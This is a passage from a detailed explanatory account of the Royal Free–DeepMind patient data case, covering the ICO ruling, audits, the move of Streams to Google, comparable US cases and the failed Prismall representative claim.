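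The case against the decision is that DeepMind helped set the purpose of the tests, which is a controller's role. In her June 2016 letter, *Your attendance at the National Data Guardian's Panel*, Caldicott (2016) had asked whether the contract was really one between two controllers, and had noted DeepMind's long-term wish to create a better algorithm than the NHS's. The trust said that the contract was not between two controllers, but also that it had drafted the contract jointly with DeepMind. Critics could argue that a company that designs a product, helps write the terms for testing it and hopes to develop it further has its own purpose in running the tests.

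European case law gave this argument some support. In its 2014 *Google Spain* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "controller" broadly, and Basu and Guinchard read it as covering any organisation with real influence over the decisions. They did not decide whether DeepMind was a controller, because the trust would have had the main responsibility either way. The answer mattered much more for DeepMind, because a controller could be fined and would have needed its own legal ground for holding the records.

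A broad definition of "controller" would cover every supplier of hospital software, since they all design their products and choose technical methods, but few people would call them all controllers of the hospital's records. The trust's clinicians had also been the ones who approached DeepMind, and NHS safety rules required the trust to test the app. The argument that DeepMind was a controller is strongest for the work of refining the prototype, which benefited a product the company hoped to supply to other hospitals.

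The ICO had good evidence about what DeepMind did with the records, but its published reasons include less about who decided to transfer so many. Denham's remark about the trust's responsibilities covered the period of her investigation, which began months after the transfer. She also found that the contract did not limit DeepMind's use of the data tightly enough. A loose contract does not make a processor a controller, but it is only weak evidence that the hospital was in charge.

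### DeepMind's public response

Suleyman and King (2017) responded for DeepMind on the day of the ruling in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*. They welcomed the outcome and stressed that the findings concerned the trust, but admitted that DeepMind had underestimated how complicated the NHS and its data rules were. They also admitted that DeepMind had thought of its work as technology for clinicians rather than something that patients and the public should help to shape. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," they wrote.

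They also conceded that the 2015 agreement should have been more detailed and that DeepMind should have publicised the project from the start. They pointed to the replacement contract of November 2016, the publication of later contracts and the nine independent reviewers as improvements. They did not offer to return any records.

Suleyman and King also wrote that nobody had raised issues about the safety or security of the data. No leak had been reported, but Denham had found a breach of principle seven, the Act's security principle, because the contract was weak. Suleyman and King's admissions were about openness and consultation, and they left the trust to address whether DeepMind had received too much data.

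### The 2018 audit

The trust hired the law firm Linklaters to carry out the audit and published the report in June 2018. The ICO's press release had called for an audit "of the trial", meaning the tests, but *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* (King, 2018) described an audit of the trust's current arrangements with DeepMind. The campaign group medConfidential pointed out that Linklaters had excluded any review of problems that arose before its appointment, and complained that the trust had therefore still not justified collecting 1.6 million records in the first place.

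Linklaters concluded that the trust's use of Streams was lawful, with some room for improvement. According to Royal Free London, the auditors found that DeepMind used patient information only to provide Streams, under the trust's direction, and that Streams used a simple decision tree rather than artificial intelligence. They found no reason to doubt the security of the data. Computer Weekly contrasted this verdict with the ICO's, but the ICO had ruled on the earlier tests, while Linklaters mainly assessed the service as it operated in 2018.

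The auditors accepted that the trust could keep every patient's records in Streams because it could not predict who would need assessing for kidney injury. They also reported that the trust's systems could not supply live data on request, which counted against Powles and Hodson's proposal to fetch a patient's history only after a blood test. medConfidential replied that the auditors had described this limitation as temporary, and asked whether DeepMind would delete the excess data once the trust had fixed its systems. The group said DeepMind by then held eight years of data, up from five in 2015. Basu and Guinchard found that the trust had no schedule for removing old records.

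Linklaters also revisited the dispute over direct care, arguing that testing Streams was part of care because the trust's only aim was to use the app for patients later. It proposed a different test of confidentiality from Caldicott's, under which a disclosure would breach confidence only if it would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. The patient's expectations would not be decisive.

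Denham asked Caldicott for her opinion of this argument on 9 August 2018, in a letter headed "Common law duty of confidentiality". Caldicott replied on 21 August that she fundamentally disagreed. Linklaters had relied heavily on *Source Informatics*, a 2000 case about anonymised information decided before the Human Rights Act came into force, and later judgments had given more weight to what a patient could reasonably expect. She also rejected the auditors' view that a breach required harm beyond the loss of privacy, but acknowledged that only the courts could settle the common law.

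The disagreement affects far more than Streams. Doctors who believe in a project will usually have a clear conscience about sharing data for it, so under Linklaters' test a hospital could give a company many records without patients knowing. Caldicott's test requires the hospital to consider what patients have been told, and she advised that the more unexpected the use, the harder the hospital must work to explain it.

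### The end of the case in 2019

The ICO closed the case on 31 July 2019. It said that the trust had done everything it had promised, and that the ICO had "no further outstanding concerns" about the "current processing" of patients' data in the app. This conclusion covered only the live service, so the ICO did not withdraw its findings about the tests. According to Basu and Guinchard, the ICO also said that it did not endorse the audit and that, after taking legal advice, it considered Linklaters mistaken about the duty of confidence.

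Basu and Guinchard thought the ICO should have corrected the audit's errors on data protection. They considered it plainly wrong for Linklaters to justify testing under the GDPR's provision for medical care. Linklaters had also asked whether the use of data was "reasonably necessary", a lower standard than the ICO's own guidance set. They warned that other hospitals might read the ICO's silence as approval. The error about testing made little difference to Streams by 2019, since the tests had ended, but it could matter to the next hospital that wanted to test a company's software on patient records.

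Caldicott published her correspondence with Denham in August 2019. She wrote that hospitals were asking for clearer rules and that her office was helping the Health Research Authority revise its guidance on developing healthcare technology. In *Data driven innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use*, she called the case a "cautionary tale" for other providers.

### What changed for DeepMind

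The regulators did not stop DeepMind's access to the records. The best opportunity to end it was in October 2016, when no patient's care depended on the records and Caldicott considered suggesting that the trust take them back. After Streams went live, the same dataset that the trust had unlawfully supplied for testing became the basis of a clinical service, and removing it would have affected patients.

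The regulators imposed conditions, mostly on the trust. Three of the audit's recommendations concerned DeepMind. Its contract should require it to warn the trust about unlawful instructions, the checks on staff with remote access should continue, and the two sides should end their January 2016 memorandum of understanding. The GDPR had already required processors to give such warnings since May 2018. The memorandum had set out broader plans for AI in the trust's hospitals, but King described it as no longer relevant to DeepMind's work, so ending it had little effect on the company.

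Nobody paid a fine, and the only formal finding of a breach was against the hospital. DeepMind suffered bad publicity and changed its contracts and public communications, but mostly before the ruling, when journalists and campaigners were asking questions.

DeepMind also kept the records and the app. Deleting the records would have stopped Streams from working at the Royal Free, but it would have changed the software little, because Streams applied the NHS's published rules and had not been trained on the data. The undertaking gave patients no compensation, and a later attempt to win damages from Google and DeepMind in court failed.

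## Google's access to hospital data after the ruling, 2017–2023

DeepMind kept signing up hospitals while the ICO investigated the Royal Free and after it ruled against the trust. Imperial College Healthcare in London agreed to use Streams in December 2016 (Digital Health, *Google Deepmind and Imperial in streams deal*, 2016). Taunton and Somerset signed up on 21 June 2017, less than two weeks before the ruling (Digital Health, *Google’s DeepMind will deploy Streams at Taunton and Somerset*, 2017). On 5 November 2017, DeepMind announced a five-year deal with Yeovil District Hospital, its fourth Streams customer (DeepMind, *Bringing Streams to Yeovil District Hospital NHS Foundation Trust*, 2017). Two more London trusts, Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London Hospitals (UCLH), had agreed research projects with the company in 2016.

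### The later Streams contracts

The later contracts were with DeepMind rather than Google UK, and were narrower than the Royal Free's 2015 agreement. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) found clear restrictions on the use of data in every contract it reviewed. DeepMind told the panel that Taunton and Yeovil had modelled their contracts on Imperial's and on the Royal Free's, which was rewritten in November 2016. Each hospital had adjusted the terms to its own circumstances.

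The Royal Free's new contract was supposed to let it see who had used its data. Suleyman (2016), in *Working with the NHS to build lifesaving technology*, also promised a system that would let the trust check this continually. DeepMind was still developing that system in June 2018.

DeepMind published the contract and Yeovil's hospital published its privacy impact assessment before DeepMind had processed any of the hospital's records. The two organisations also promised events and notices so that patients could ask questions first. The Royal Free's patients had been given no chance in 2015 to find out about their hospital's project or ask questions before it affected them.

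How much data DeepMind received still depended on the hospital. The Royal Free went on supplying records of everyone it had treated, while Yeovil sent only those of recent patients. In HSJ's *Yeovil trust to work with artificial intelligence company*, Yeovil's chief clinical information officer said the hospital was "not sharing data" with DeepMind, only instructing it to carry out specific processing. This fairly described a processor's legal role, but it was a confusing thing to tell patients because an outside company would still handle their records.

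TechCrunch reported that DeepMind supplied Streams essentially free for the first five years. The contracts did not let the company use the records for its own purposes, so it stood to benefit instead from developing a product alongside working clinicians and becoming an established NHS supplier. The review panel worried that hospitals might find it hard to leave once they depended on the app, but was encouraged that DeepMind had adopted an open standard for exchanging records, which would make it easier for a rival to take over.

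### The independent reviewers

DeepMind announced its Independent Review Panel in February 2016, when it launched its health division and before the press had examined the Royal Free deal. The nine unpaid members included Julian Huppert, a former MP who chaired the panel, and Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*. According to its first report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017), the panel had £50,000 a year from DeepMind, hired its own experts without needing approval, and could speak to the press at any time. Its only obligation was to publish an annual report. It could not stop a project or require DeepMind to follow its advice.

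For that first report, published in the same week as the ICO's ruling, the panel commissioned a legal opinion from Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve. Wainman concluded that DeepMind had been only a data processor and found no evidence that it had breached its contract or patients' confidence. The panel therefore treated the legality of the tests as a matter for the Royal Free, whose conduct it had no role in reviewing. This was consistent with the ICO's view, but it meant that DeepMind's own watchdog did not examine whether the company should have accepted 1.6 million records. The panel also hired security consultants, who found 11 weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium.

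The second report, in June 2018, dealt with Alphabet, the parent company of both DeepMind and Google. The panel asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet told it to do something it had promised not to do. It recommended that DeepMind specify what data it could ever transfer to other parts of Alphabet, and look for ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

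The same report recorded new terms for the panel. Members would receive £6,157 a year and would give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on new appointments. The panel agreed, although the terms gave the company more influence over its reviewers than before.

Five months later DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel had been designed for a UK entity and was "unlikely to be the right structure in the future". In April 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google was disbanding the panel. According to Engadget's summary of the report, *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, members had questioned their access to information and the power of their recommendations. In 2017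 the panel had written that DeepMind was very open with it, so either its experience had worsened or members had held doubts they did not publish. Medical Device Network reported that Google had announced no plans for a similar panel, or for publishing its NHS contracts as DeepMind had done.

### The move to Google

In *Scaling Streams with Google* (13 November 2018), Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced that the Streams team would move to Google. They wanted to turn Streams into an "AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere" and said Google had the scale to do it. The team would stay in London under Dominic King, and hospitals would still make the decisions about patient data.

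Google needed the hospital trusts' agreement to take over the contracts, because under English law everyone involved must agree before one party to a contract can be replaced with another. DeepMind (2019) said it had given the trusts time to ask questions and decide whether to agree. Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019) reported that five of the six had agreed by September 2019.

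| Trust | Agreement with DeepMind | Purpose | Position in September 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Free London | 2015, replaced November 2016 | Streams | In use; contract moved to Google |
| Moorfields | July 2016 | Research on eye scans | Contract moved to Google |
| UCLH | 2016 | Research on radiotherapy planning | Contract moved to Google |
| Imperial | December 2016 | Streams | In use; contract moved to Google |
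| Taunton and Somerset | June 2017 | Streams | Stopped after a 2018 pilot; contract moved to Google |
| Yeovil | November 2017 | Streams | Contract ended |

Yeovil said it did not need the app. It did not cite privacy, though a former guardian of patient confidentiality at the hospital praised the decision on privacy grounds in a comment under Digital Health's article.

The move appeared to contradict what DeepMind had told patients. In 2016 Suleyman had said that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", as Digital Health reported when the move became public. DeepMind's website had made a similar promise, which privacy campaigners shared again on Twitter (Healthcare Innovation's *Health privacy advocates worry DeepMind will break its promise*).

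The promise can be read narrowly, to mean that nobody would link a patient's blood tests to their Gmail or advertising profile. There is no public evidence that Google did this, and the contracts prohibited it. But the promise also covered Google's "products or services". Streams had now become a Google product, and the Royal Free was planning to move its data to Google's cloud, partly to extend the app to Barnet Hospital, so on a literal reading DeepMind broke its word. The review panel had pointed out the ambiguity in June 2018, because DeepMind's breast cancer project was already going to use Google's cloud, and had asked the company to explain the promise in simple language.

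Julia Powles, who had warned in a 2017 paper with Hodson that these assurances had little legal basis, said DeepMind had spent two years promising that this would not happen. Huppert, who had by then left the panel, was confident that Google would handle the data well because it remained "under the strict control of the NHS hospitals". BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* reported both views. Huppert was right about the law, but Suleyman had made a public promise to patients that went further than the contracts. Only the hospitals could enforce the contracts, and five of them accepted the change.

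### The evaluation and withdrawal of Streams

University College London researchers led an evaluation of the app at the Royal Free, published in July 2019. Specialists now responded to urgent kidney cases in 14 minutes or less, rather than hours, according to Med-Tech News. The average cost of an admission with kidney injury fell by 17%, or £2,123 (Digital Health's *DeepMind’s Streams app saves £2,000 per patient, peer review finds* (2019)). That figure left out the cost of providing the technology.

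The effect on patients' health was much less clear. *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management in hospital emergency admissions* (Connell et al., 2019) compared emergency patients before and after the app's introduction, and included a comparison hospital without it. The study found no immediate change in kidney recovery, survival or length of stay. Recovery rates at the Royal Free improved gradually, but the difference from the comparison hospital was not statistically significant. The trust had introduced a specialist response team and a treatment protocol along with the app, so the study could not show how much of the faster response was due to the software.

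Google decided to shut Streams down in 2021. Business Insider's *Google is pulling the plug on Streams* (2021) reported the decision on 27 August, shortly after Google had begun dismantling its health division. Olsen's *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* reported that nearly all the NHS trusts had already stopped using the app and that the Royal Free would keep using it for the near future. Google told her it had made the decision before the reorganisation.

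The Royal Free's five-year contract was due to end that November anyway. Under the UK GDPR, a processor must delete or return personal data when its services end, whichever the controller chooses. Google's right to hold the Streams records therefore ended with the service, without the need for a regulator's order.

### Research on eye scans, veterans' records and mammograms

For DeepMind's machine learning research, by contrast, hospitals removed identifying details before transferring data, and researchers obtained approval before starting work. Powles and Hodson, who had strongly criticised the Royal Free agreement, acknowledged that DeepMind and its partners had been clear about how much data these projects would use and why.

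At Moorfields the data were three-dimensional scans of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw et al., 2018) describes a system trained on 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients, a small part of the roughly one million scans in the original plan. The researchers tested it on 997 other patients by having it judge how urgently each needed to see a specialist. Its error rate was 5.5%, about the same as the two best of eight human experts. The researchers had ethical approval and used anonymised scans, so they did not ask each patient for consent.

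Moorfields kept control of the database, which DeepMind had helped to clean and label. The review panel reported in 2018 that the hospital could offer it to other researchers and stop supplying it to DeepMind. Stopping the supply would not by itself have removed what a model had already learned from the scans. Other scientists soon used the database, and eight posters at one international conference drew on it.

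The American project was much larger. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, supplied the records of 703,782 adults. It removed identifying details under American health privacy rules, and an ethics board approved the research. Tomašev and colleagues (2019), in *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury*, trained a model to predict kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. It predicted 55.8% of cases that occurred in hospital and 90.2% of those that later needed dialysis, with two false alerts for every correct one. Only about 6% of the patients were women, and the model was less accurate for them. DeepMind used the data in a secure data centre, while other researchers had to apply to the VA for access.

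The mammograms came mainly from OPTIMAM, a British research database funded by Cancer Research UK and based at the Royal Surrey County Hospital. The database already had ethical approval for use by commercial researchers, and research groups around the world had used it for years. DeepMind began with images from around 7,500 women, according to the panel, and the project then grew. Google said it had trained the system on images from more than 76,000 women in the UK and 15,000 in the US. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) reports a test on 25,856 British and 3,097 American women. Compared with the radiologist who first read each British scan, the system had a false-alarm rate 1.2 percentage points lower and a missed-cancer rate 2.7 points lower. The American reductions were larger, at 5.7 and 9.4 points. The database stayed with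 its British owners, but the images that Google's researchers used were held on Google's cloud.

All three projects were retrospective, so the researchers tested their systems on old records and did not use the systems to treat patients. Each project's legal basis was research approval and the removal of identifying details. DeepMind had received the Royal Free records without research approval and with identifying details still in them.

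### How American law treats hospital partners

American hospitals can give companies patient data without asking the patients, under rules made through the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Three routes matter here:

- **Business associates.** A hospital can give identifiable records to a company that works for it under a written contract. The work must serve treatment, payment or "health care operations", a category that includes improving the quality of care. The company may use the records only as the contract and HIPAA allow.
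- **Limited data sets.** For research, a hospital can remove names, street addresses and record numbers but leave in dates and postcodes. The recipient has to sign an agreement not to identify or contact anyone.
- **De-identified data.** If the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including exact dates, or an expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small, HIPAA no longer applies.

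The business associate route resembles the British arrangement between controller and processor. But HIPAA has no test of whether patients would have expected the disclosure, which was the deciding question for Dame Fiona Caldicott in the Royal Free case. Much of what the trust did in 2015 could probably have counted as health care operations in the US, though the number of records might still have been a problem because HIPAA generally limits such disclosures to the minimum necessary. American law was stricter in one respect, because federal regulators have been able to penalise business associates directly since 2013, whereas the ICO could not fine processors under the 1998 Act.

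Google used this route for Project Nightingale, its work for Ascension, a Catholic hospital group operating in 21 states. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the project on 11 November 2019, reporting that Google was receiving names, diagnoses and laboratory results for tens of millions of patients, that at least 150 Google employees had access, and that Ascension had told neither patients nor doctors. The companies confirmed the partnership the same day. Google said it was moving Ascension's systems to its cloud and building tools for clinicians under a business associate agreement. It also said it would not combine the records with its consumer data.

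The federal Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA, opened an inquiry within days. Its director, Roger Severino, said he wanted to make sure that the two organisations had fully implemented HIPAA's protections. The office announced no penalty. In 2021 Google was still testing a record-search tool called Care Studio with Ascension's clinicians. Keeping the arrangement from patients would not by itself have breached HIPAA, which does not require a hospital to tell patients which companies it has hired.

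The other dispute was about research. The University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google the records of adults it had treated between 2010 and 2016. Staff had removed names and other direct identifiers, and deleted identifying details from doctors' notes, but left in the dates of treatment. Because of the dates, the records were not fully de-identified under HIPAA's list of identifiers, so the transfer relied on the rules for limited data sets. Google signed a data use agreement that banned it from trying to identify patients. *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar et al., 2018) used these records and data from a San Francisco hospital, covering 114,003 patients in total, to predict deaths, readmissions and long stays.

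Matt Dinerstein, a patient in Chicago in 2015, sued Google and the University of Chicago in June 2019 on behalf of himself and other patients. He argued that Google could identify the patients by matching treatment dates with the location data it collected from their phones. He also argued that the university had in effect sold the records, because in return it received a licence to use the models Google trained.

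HIPAA does not let patients sue over a breach, so Dinerstein had to rely on other claims, such as breach of contract and invasion of privacy. In September 2020 a federal district court dismissed the case, mainly because he had not shown a financial loss. In July 2023 a federal appeals court held that he had no right to bring the case because he had not suffered a concrete injury; he did not claim that Google had identified him or tried to. The court therefore never decided whether the transfer had been lawful.

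Almost any patient in Dinerstein's position would face the same problem. Only Google would know whether it had matched the records to its own data, and a patient without evidence of matching could not get far enough in court to find out. The main protection was the promise in the data use agreement, which the university could enforce but patients could not.

### How much was due to the regulators

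Ascension's agreement, a rough comparison for the British contracts, kept Google as a hired supplier and barred it from combining patient records with consumer data, although no American regulator had required these terms. DeepMind would therefore probably have accepted similar restrictions in Britain eventually. British scrutiny seems to have brought them forward, though the pressure came from journalists' and regulators' questions in 2016, not from the ICO's later ruling.

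Scrutiny had a clearer effect on openness. Yeovil's patients were promised information before any transfer, while Ascension's patients learned about theirs from a newspaper. Some of this openness came before the ruling. A privacy assessment for Taunton was available by 11 July 2017, when a reader commented on Digital Health that it did not mention the duty of confidentiality. After the ruling, other hospitals had a good reason to do the same, because the ICO had held the Royal Free responsible and taken no action against DeepMind. DeepMind voluntarily published contracts and paid for independent reviewers, but the reviewers were not kept after the move to Google.

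Business reasons explain the decline in Google's access to identifiable NHS records better than the ruling does. Yeovil was the last of the six trusts to sign up, and the ruling may have discouraged others. But Yeovil left because it did not need Streams, and the review panel had doubted that the app would suit ordinary hospitals. The Royal Free had a dedicated kidney team to answer the alerts, which a typical district hospital would lack.

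The dispute may also have affected where DeepMind did its research. The company never carried out the machine learning research it had planned with the Royal Free's records. It later built its kidney prediction model with the VA, whose large collection of electronic records would have been attractive in any case. TechCrunch reported that DeepMind said it dropped the London plan because clinicians had more urgent needs than AI.

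## The patients' failed claim against Google and DeepMind, 2021–2024

The ICO's undertaking bound only the trust and gave patients no money, so anyone who wanted compensation had to go to court. Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free, sued Google UK and DeepMind but not the hospital. He brought the claim on behalf of all the patients whose records had gone to DeepMind, about 1.6 million people. His solicitors were Mishcon de Reya, and LCM Funding, a commercial litigation funder, backed the case.

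If the claim had succeeded, damages of just £10 for each patient would have cost Google £16 million, 32 times the ICO's maximum fine in 2017.

According to the High Court's judgment in *Prismall v Google UK* (2023), Prismall began a claim under data protection law on 28 September 2021 and dropped it four months later. In April 2022 he brought a new claim for misuse of private information, a civil wrong that English judges developed from the right to a private life.

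### Why Prismall abandoned data protection law

Six weeks after Prismall's first claim began, the UK Supreme Court decided a similar case against Google. Richard Lloyd, who also had a litigation funder, wanted to claim damages for more than 4 million iPhone users. He alleged that Google had secretly tracked their web browsing in 2011 and 2012, and suggested £750 each, or about £3 billion in total (*Lloyd v Google LLC*, 2021).

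England has no general procedure for class actions. The government rejected one in 2009, and Parliament has since allowed class actions only in competition law. Lloyd instead used an old court rule that lets one person sue on behalf of others who have "the same interest" in a claim. He could recover money this way only if the court did not have to assess each person's loss. He therefore argued that every user had lost control of their data and deserved the same sum for that alone.

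The justices unanimously rejected the argument. The Data Protection Act 1998 compensated people for "damage", which the court took to mean financial loss, injury or distress, so loss of control did not count. Lloyd would also have had to show what Google had done with each person's data. Prismall relied on the same Act and could not avoid the ruling. His first claim may have had another weakness, because the Act gave compensation only for breaches by a data controller, and the ICO had treated DeepMind as a processor.

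A claim for misuse of private information looked more promising. Judges had already awarded damages for loss of control to victims of phone hacking by Mirror Group Newspapers. Brick Court Chambers' *Scope for representative proceedings for misuse of private information* (2023) notes that the Lloyd judgment appeared to leave room for a class claim on this basis. But Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, also suggested that Mr Lloyd might have avoided such a claim because a court might need evidence about each person to decide whether their information was private.

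### How a representative action works

The procedure that Lloyd and Prismall used is called a representative action. In Prismall's case it worked like this:

1. One person sues for everyone in a defined class. The others do not have to agree or even know about the case, but the result normally binds them.
2. The claimant leaves out everything that differs from one member to another. Prismall asked only for the damages that the member with the weakest claim would deserve. Anyone who wanted more would have to leave the class and sue separately.
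3. The judge works out the minimum facts that apply to every member, and asks whether a patient with only those facts would have a realistic chance of winning.
4. If not, the members do not have the same interest, and the claim fails for all of them.

Suppose the class had only two members, Margaret and Tom, and DeepMind received both of their hospital records. Margaret has had kidney disease and depression for ten years, and the hospital holds hundreds of her test results, which she has never discussed outside her family. Tom went to the emergency department once with a sprained wrist, and that evening he posted the name of the hospital, the injury and the treatment on social media.

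If they sued separately, Margaret would have a strong claim, but Tom's would be very weak because DeepMind learned only what he had already made public about himself. If they sued jointly and the court took Margaret's history into account, her case would depend on facts that Tom does not share, so they would not have the same interest. If the court ignored her history, it would have to treat her as another patient with one minor, publicised visit, and she would lose for the same reason as Tom.

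To solve the problem by removing patients like Tom, the lawyers would have had to find them all among the 1.6 million members of the real class, most of whom were unidentified. They would also have had to decide how much publicity was too much, since one patient might have posted a full account and another only a photograph of the waiting room.

### The two sides' arguments

Prismall's barrister, Timothy Pitt-Payne, alleged that Google and DeepMind had misused the records by obtaining them under a contract that allowed the companies to do more than build Streams, storing them before the app was ready, using them in research and development, and using them to improve their commercial prospects. He did not challenge the use of records in Streams after it went live in February 2017.

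To cover patients like Tom, Pitt-Payne argued for a general rule that information created when a patient sees a doctor is always private, even if it is trivial or the patient has published it, except when it is used for direct care. Under that rule, Tom and Margaret would both have had a claim. NHS confidentiality guidance gave the rule some support, since a doctor may not hand over a patient's file just because the patient has talked about an illness.

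Antony White, representing Google and DeepMind, replied that whether information is private depends on all the circumstances, and that a claim without individual evidence could not cover them. Some patients had publicised their treatment in the press. He also argued that the companies had used the records only for direct care and that their wider plans had come to nothing.

The companies asked the court to end the case before they had filed a defence. Google's main witness was Cían Hughes, a doctor who had been central to developing Streams. He explained that the trust had already been sending data to University College London for an earlier kidney project. In October 2015 it redirected that feed to DeepMind because this was easier than closing it and setting up a new one. This helps to explain why DeepMind received the records so long before it needed them, but convenience was a poor reason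 to send them.

Hughes also said that the trust had sent up to four years of past records, not five, because much of the older data was unusable. In 2016–17 the trust had asked DeepMind to delete all data from before about November 2014. If so, DeepMind held less than four years of data in mid-2018, not the eight that medConfidential had claimed.

### The High Court's decision

Mrs Justice Heather Williams ruled for the companies on 19 May 2023. She rejected Pitt-Payne's general rule because privacy claims must reach a minimum level of seriousness. Without that threshold, she reasoned, a hospital could infringe a patient's right to a private life by posting an innocuous letter to the wrong address.

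She then listed 11 features of the weakest possible claim. The patient had visited a Royal Free hospital once, for nothing sensitive, and might have left without seeing a clinician. The record gave a name, part of an address and little or nothing about the complaint. The patient had not consented, but had already made the visit public. DeepMind had stored the record securely for up to a year before the app needed it, nobody had opened it, and the patient was not upset. The judge held that such a person had no realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy, which exists when a reasonable person in the same position would expect the information to stay private.

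The same patient would have received no more than nominal damages for loss of control. DeepMind would have needed the records eventually to run Streams, so the High Court would have counted only the months DeepMind held them before it needed them.

This patient was far from typical. The Linklaters audit had found an average of more than 100 electronic messages for each patient. Hughes gave evidence that single visits were not unusual and that people often left the emergency department without being seen. Some patients therefore probably did come close to the judge's description, and under the rule it did not matter how few they were.

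The judge also disagreed with Dame Fiona Caldicott about testing, finding that the final safety tests were clearly direct care. The judge relied on Hughes, who estimated that clinicians had opened the records of only 200 to 300 patients, all under the care of the kidney team, to compare the app's results with their own. He said these tests had nothing to do with refining the app's design, although the trust had told Caldicott the opposite in 2016. No trial took place, so Prismall's lawyers never cross-examined Hughes about the difference.

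Hughes's estimate helped Google in court because it made the use of patients' records look small, but it also strengthens the ICO's finding that the trust sent too much data. If the tests used 300 patients' records, DeepMind received more than 5,000 people's records for every one that a clinician opened.

The judge thought Prismall had a realistic prospect of showing that sending the records about 16 months before the app went live, and storing them for some of that time, was not direct care. But this was only one step in the claim, which failed on other grounds.

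### The Court of Appeal's decision

Three Court of Appeal judges dismissed Prismall's appeal on 11 December 2024. In *Prismall v Google* (2024), they said that patients will normally, but not always, have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their medical notes. They gave the example of someone who goes to hospital with a suspected broken leg, learns that it is only bruised, and posts the whole story online. A patient who published some details would not necessarily lose their privacy in the rest of the file.

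White had cited a newspaper interview in which Prismall discussed his liver transplant to encourage organ donation, and another in which a new mother described her treatment with the help of Streams. The court called Google's reliance on their "altruistic behaviour" unattractive, given that Google had used large quantities of patients' data commercially without their knowledge. It still accepted the legal point, and said that a class claim for misuse of private information would always be "very difficult to bring".

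Prismall may have had a chance to continue with a smaller class. The judge's reasons did not seem to apply to people included because of X-ray records or blood tests sent in by GPs. During the appeal, the judges asked whether Prismall wanted to continue with those groups alone if he lost on the rest, but Pitt-Payne did not ask to do so. White suggested that the smaller class would not have been worth the cost. The court said it could not tell whether that was the reason.

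Neither court decided whether the transfer had been lawful, just as the American appeals court had not in the Dinerstein case. The Court of Appeal stressed that its judgment was not about whether patients had valid claims, and both sides accepted that individual patients might sue and win, time limits aside. The Court of Appeal also did not decide how far direct care extends. The High Court's view of the tests therefore remains a finding from a case that never reached trial, and it conflicts with the ICO's conclusion.

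### What patients can still do

The law reporter ICLR's history of *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* shows no appeal to the Supreme Court. The usual time limit for this kind of claim is six years, so most Royal Free patients were probably too late to sue individually by the time Prismall's appeal failed.

Patients in a future case could sue together and each provide their own evidence. In the blog post *Prismall in the Court of Appeal* (Panopticon, 2024), the barrister Robin Hopkins, whose chambers represented Prismall, points to group litigation orders and to ordinary claims with many named claimants. Margaret could join such a claim without Tom's post affecting her. But each claimant has to sign up, and claims worth a few hundred pounds may cost more to run than they bring in. Hopkins adds that funders prefer representative actions because they cover far more people.

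In Lloyd, the Supreme Court had suggested a two-stage method in which one person asks a court to declare that a company broke the law, and individuals then claim damages. This would suit a case like the Royal Free's, where nobody had told any of the patients. Prismall did not propose it, and the High Court accepted that it would not have been financially viable. RPC's *The Supreme Court hands down judgment in Lloyd v Google* explains that winning the first stage brings no money to funders or claimants. Shareholders of the drug company Indivior and the consumer goods group Reckitt Benckiser later tried the two-stage method. The courts struck out their claims, and Freshfields' *UK Supreme Court refuses permission to appeal strike out* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal.

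Data protection claims with individual evidence have become easier since Prismall lost. In August 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled for 432 current and former Sussex police officers after a pension administrator, Equiniti, posted their benefit statements to the wrong addresses. *Court of Appeal confirms no de minimis principle applies in data protection claims* (Curtain and Foster, 2025) explains that these claims need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, although claims for misuse of private information still must. Fear of what might happen to the data can be enough for compensation, according to Osborne Clarke's *To Equiniti and beyond* (2025).

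Equiniti appealed to the Supreme Court, which listed the hearing for 7 and 8 October 2026. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Michael Farley and 431 others v Paymaster (1836) Limited*, the issue is whether a threshold of seriousness applies under the GDPR and the 2018 Act. A ruling for Equiniti would make small claims by patients harder again. A ruling for the officers would not revive claims like Prismall's, because each officer sued in their own name.

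### Damages as a deterrent

Google paid the Royal Free's patients nothing, and the ruling made similar claims less of a threat to other companies. Hill Dickinson's *Court of Appeal supports strike out of representative action* (2025) told businesses that the ruling signalled a "reduced risk of mass privacy litigation". 5 Essex Chambers' *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025) drew much the same conclusion.

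The iPhone case shows how much the available procedures affect what a company pays. In the United States, where regulators and consumers had better means of making Google pay, it agreed to pay a civil penalty of $22.5 million over the tracking and another $17 million to settle consumers' claims, though neither sum was large for the company. In England, it settled with three people who had sued individually, and Lloyd's claim for millions of others failed.

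Hausfeld, a law firm that brings group claims, argues in *Prismall v Google* that the government should look again at extending the competition-law procedure for such claims to data protection. Under that procedure, a claim can cover everyone affected unless they opt out, and a court can award damages without proof of each person's loss. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed much of data protection law but did not introduce such a procedure.

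## How NHS data-access rules changed, 2018–2026

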